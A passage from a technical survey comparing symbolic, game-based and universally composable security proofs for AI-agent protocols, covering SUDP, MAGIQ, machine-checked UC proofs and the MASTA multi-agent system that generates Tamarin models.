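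The core of the proof is a reduction. Suppose an attacker gets the custodian to refund 1,200 dollars when Alice approved 120. Either Alice never signed the value that the signature covers, in which case the signature is a forgery, or she signed that value for the smaller refund, in which case two different inputs have the same hash. The attack therefore succeeds with probability at most about ε_sig + ε_hash, where ε_sig is the chance of a forgery and ε_hash is the chance of a hash collision. With the elliptic-curve signatures that Yu and colleagues chose, ε_sig is small only against classical attackers.

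The theorem also requires that the operation o include every detail that affects the outcome and that the phone display o faithfully, which no cryptographic assumption can guarantee. If o left out the currency, the agent could obtain approval for 120 yen and then request 120 dollars. Alice can also approve something harmful, or give standing approval for a type of request, which a hijacked agent could then use repeatedly.

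SUDP avoids the difficulty that mid-run takeovers cause for MAGIQ. Under its theorem, Alice stays protected even if the attacker controls her agent from the beginning, so an attacker who takes over later gains nothing extra. This is because the custodian, not the agent, holds the secrets, and the theorem assumes that nobody reads the custodian's memory while it is using those secrets.

### Comparing the methods

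| | Symbolic (SAGA, AITH) | Game-based (SUDP) | UC (MAGIQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining protocols | Usually needs a new model | Usually needs a new proof | Covered by the composition theorem if its conditions hold |
| Error bounds | None, since cryptography never fails | Come from the reductions | Come from the hybrid games, which MAGIQ's printed proof omits |
| Secrecy | Usually of whole messages | Whatever the game specifies | Everything except the stated leakage |
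| Keys stolen during a run | Easy to add | Can be part of the game | Hard to simulate, and excluded by MAGIQ |
| Checking | Largely automatic | Often by hand | Usually by hand |

Symbolic tools have a clear advantage when an attacker steals keys during a run. The analyst adds a rule that gives the attacker an agent's long-term key at any moment and records the event. Forward security, which Avizeh and colleagues left to future work, then becomes an ordinary property:

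**if two honest agents set up a session key k at time i and the attacker ever learns k, then the attacker had stolen one of their long-term keys before i.**

The commitment problem doesn't arise here, because no simulator has to produce ciphertexts before it knows the messages. The tool only has to check whether the attacker can derive k. An analyst could model prompt injection similarly, with a rule that lets the attacker choose what an agent writes but doesn't reveal the agent's keys. A model of MAGIQ would also have to include TLS, but researchers have already analysed TLS 1.3 in Tamarin.

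Game-based definitions can also account for stolen keys. The 2021 analysis of TLS 1.3 by Dowling and colleagues lets the attacker obtain long-term keys during the game and still gives bounds based on computational assumptions.

However, the assumption of perfect cryptography can hide real problems, and SUDP contains an example. Suppose Alice registers one passkey on her phone and another on her laptop. The custodian encrypts its stored data under a key K, and encrypts K under a separate key for each passkey. In the default design, the stored data includes those separate keys, so that the custodian can update everything when K changes. K and the laptop's key therefore encrypt each other.

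In the symbolic model this circle is harmless, because an attacker who has neither key can't decrypt either ciphertext. But the usual definitions of secure encryption don't cover messages that depend on the encryption key, and some schemes that meet those definitions become insecure when used this way. For this part of their proof, Yu and colleagues needed the extra assumption of key-dependent-message security, which a symbolic analysis would not have revealed to be necessary.

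Similarly, the textbook RSA attack, in which an eavesdropper combines three encryptions of the same message, uses arithmetic on ciphertexts. The symbolic attacker can't do this arithmetic unless the analyst adds it to the model.

Ordinary symbolic secrecy also allows partial leaks. If Bob's agent sends the title of an appointment, the property holds as long as the attacker can't derive the whole title, even if its length reveals that it is "chemotherapy" rather than "lunch". Tools can test a stronger property by comparing two versions of a protocol that differ only in the secret. That comparison is harder to automate, and standard models still leave out message lengths. A UC functionality has to specify such leaks, as F_Ases does.

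UC's most distinctive benefit is composition. Syros and colleagues show how to carry A2A messages inside SAGA's secure channel, but their proofs don't automatically extend to whatever else those agents do. If an agent uses the same signing key in another protocol, a signature made for that protocol might also be valid in SAGA. An analyst could put both protocols into one symbolic model, but would have to repeat the analysis for each new combination. A suitable UC proof would cover all the combinations, but only if it included the shared key in its model.

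A symbolic model therefore seems a sensible place to start for an agent protocol that already has a precise description. It can quickly expose a missing name or a replay attack, and it can include stolen keys from the beginning. UC becomes worth the effort when the protocol must work as a component in systems that nobody has designed yet.

### Simpler versions of UC

UC is difficult partly because it is so general, and several variants are meant to be easier to use. In 2015, Canetti, Cohen and Lindell published a simplified version with a fixed set of parties and built-in authenticated channels, which removes much of the bookkeeping. They proved that any protocol that can be expressed in this version is secure there if and only if it is secure in full UC. The simplified version suits a fixed group of agents computing something together, but it suits MAGIQ less well because owners register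 new agents all the time and MAGIQ's security proof has to cover authentication.

The iUC framework, which Camenisch, Krenn, Küsters and Rausch published in 2019, keeps the generality but gives designers a standard template for writing protocols. It also lets different sessions share state directly, without a separate joint-state theorem. This would be useful for MAGIQ's register of agents and its list of permitted pairs, which several functionalities use. Maurer's constructive cryptography, which dates from around 2011, treats a protocol as a way to build one resource from others, such as a secure channel from an insecure network and a shared key. The theory leaves details such as machines and running times to a lower level of abstraction.

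### Machine-checked UC proofs

In 2019, Canetti, Stoughton and Varia showed with EasyUC that a computer could check a complete UC argument. They used EasyCrypt, a program for checking cryptographic proofs, on a simple protocol for sending a secret message. Its parties agree on a key using Diffie–Hellman and then encrypt with a one-time pad, which combines each bit of the message with a bit of the key. The work had three parts:

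1. Diffie–Hellman realizes an ideal key-exchange functionality, assuming authenticated communication and a standard hardness assumption.
2. The one-time pad, with a key from that functionality, realizes an ideal secure-message functionality.
3. The complete protocol, with Diffie–Hellman in place of the ideal key exchange, therefore realizes the secure-message functionality too.

EasyCrypt checked the composition step as well as the two separate proofs. This took considerable effort for such a small protocol, partly because the proof had to specify how every message reached its recipient. The EasyUC team has since developed a specialized language that handles much of this routing. UC also requires simulators to be efficient, which EasyCrypt could not check at the time. In 2021, Barbosa and four colleagues added a way to verify running times in EasyCrypt and applied it to UC. Lochbihler, Sefidgar,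 Basin and Maurer formalized constructive cryptography in 2019 using Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that Dongol later used for agents.

MAGIQ's printed proof describes its simulators in prose and pseudocode, so a computer can't check it as written. Translating it into EasyCrypt would probably be worthwhile. The checker would have caught the mismatch between the counters in F_Ases and those in the protocol, but it would not detect that a functionality fails to protect Alice if the protocol matches that functionality perfectly.

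Designers can also use methods that fall between a symbolic model and a full UC proof. Proof Ladders, a collection of tutorials, analyses one signed Diffie–Hellman exchange in five tools. Tamarin and ProVerif treat its cryptography as perfect, while CryptoVerif, EasyCrypt and Squirrel prove computational security. CryptoVerif can find many sequences of games automatically and calculate the resulting bound. It would be a natural choice for SUDP, whose designers leave machine-checked analysis to future work.

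### Proofs written by AI

Formal models may take less effort to write as language models do more of the work. Claude Code helped write Dongol's Isabelle proofs, and *MASTA* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a protocol description in ordinary language into a complete Tamarin model without human help.

MASTA divides the work among three AI agents. The Architect writes the protocol's rules, and after each new rule Tamarin checks that an honest run can still finish. The Auditor writes the security properties. The Arbiter reads Tamarin's results and decides which of the other two should act next.

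Xiao and colleagues tested MASTA on 10 protocols and 139 altered versions, some of which contained deliberate vulnerabilities. They scored the output on how well it matched expert models and whether it reflected the alterations. MASTA had the best average on both, ahead of Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, although it ran on a weaker model, Qwen 3.5-plus. Without the Arbiter, its scores for writing and verifying properties fell to zero in a test on five protocols. Much of its success therefore seems to come from using Tamarin's verdicts to organize the work.

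In an automatically written model, a mistaken rule that stops every session from finishing is easy to miss. No agent ever sends a secret, so Tamarin correctly proves that the attacker never learns one. Xiao and colleagues lower the score when a proof takes far fewer steps than the expert's, since this may mean that the model does too little.

That comparison requires an expert model, which a new agent protocol won't have. Its designers can still use Tamarin to check that an honest session finishes. They also have to read the generated properties closely, because Tamarin will prove a limit of ten messages per session even if the owner wanted ten in total.
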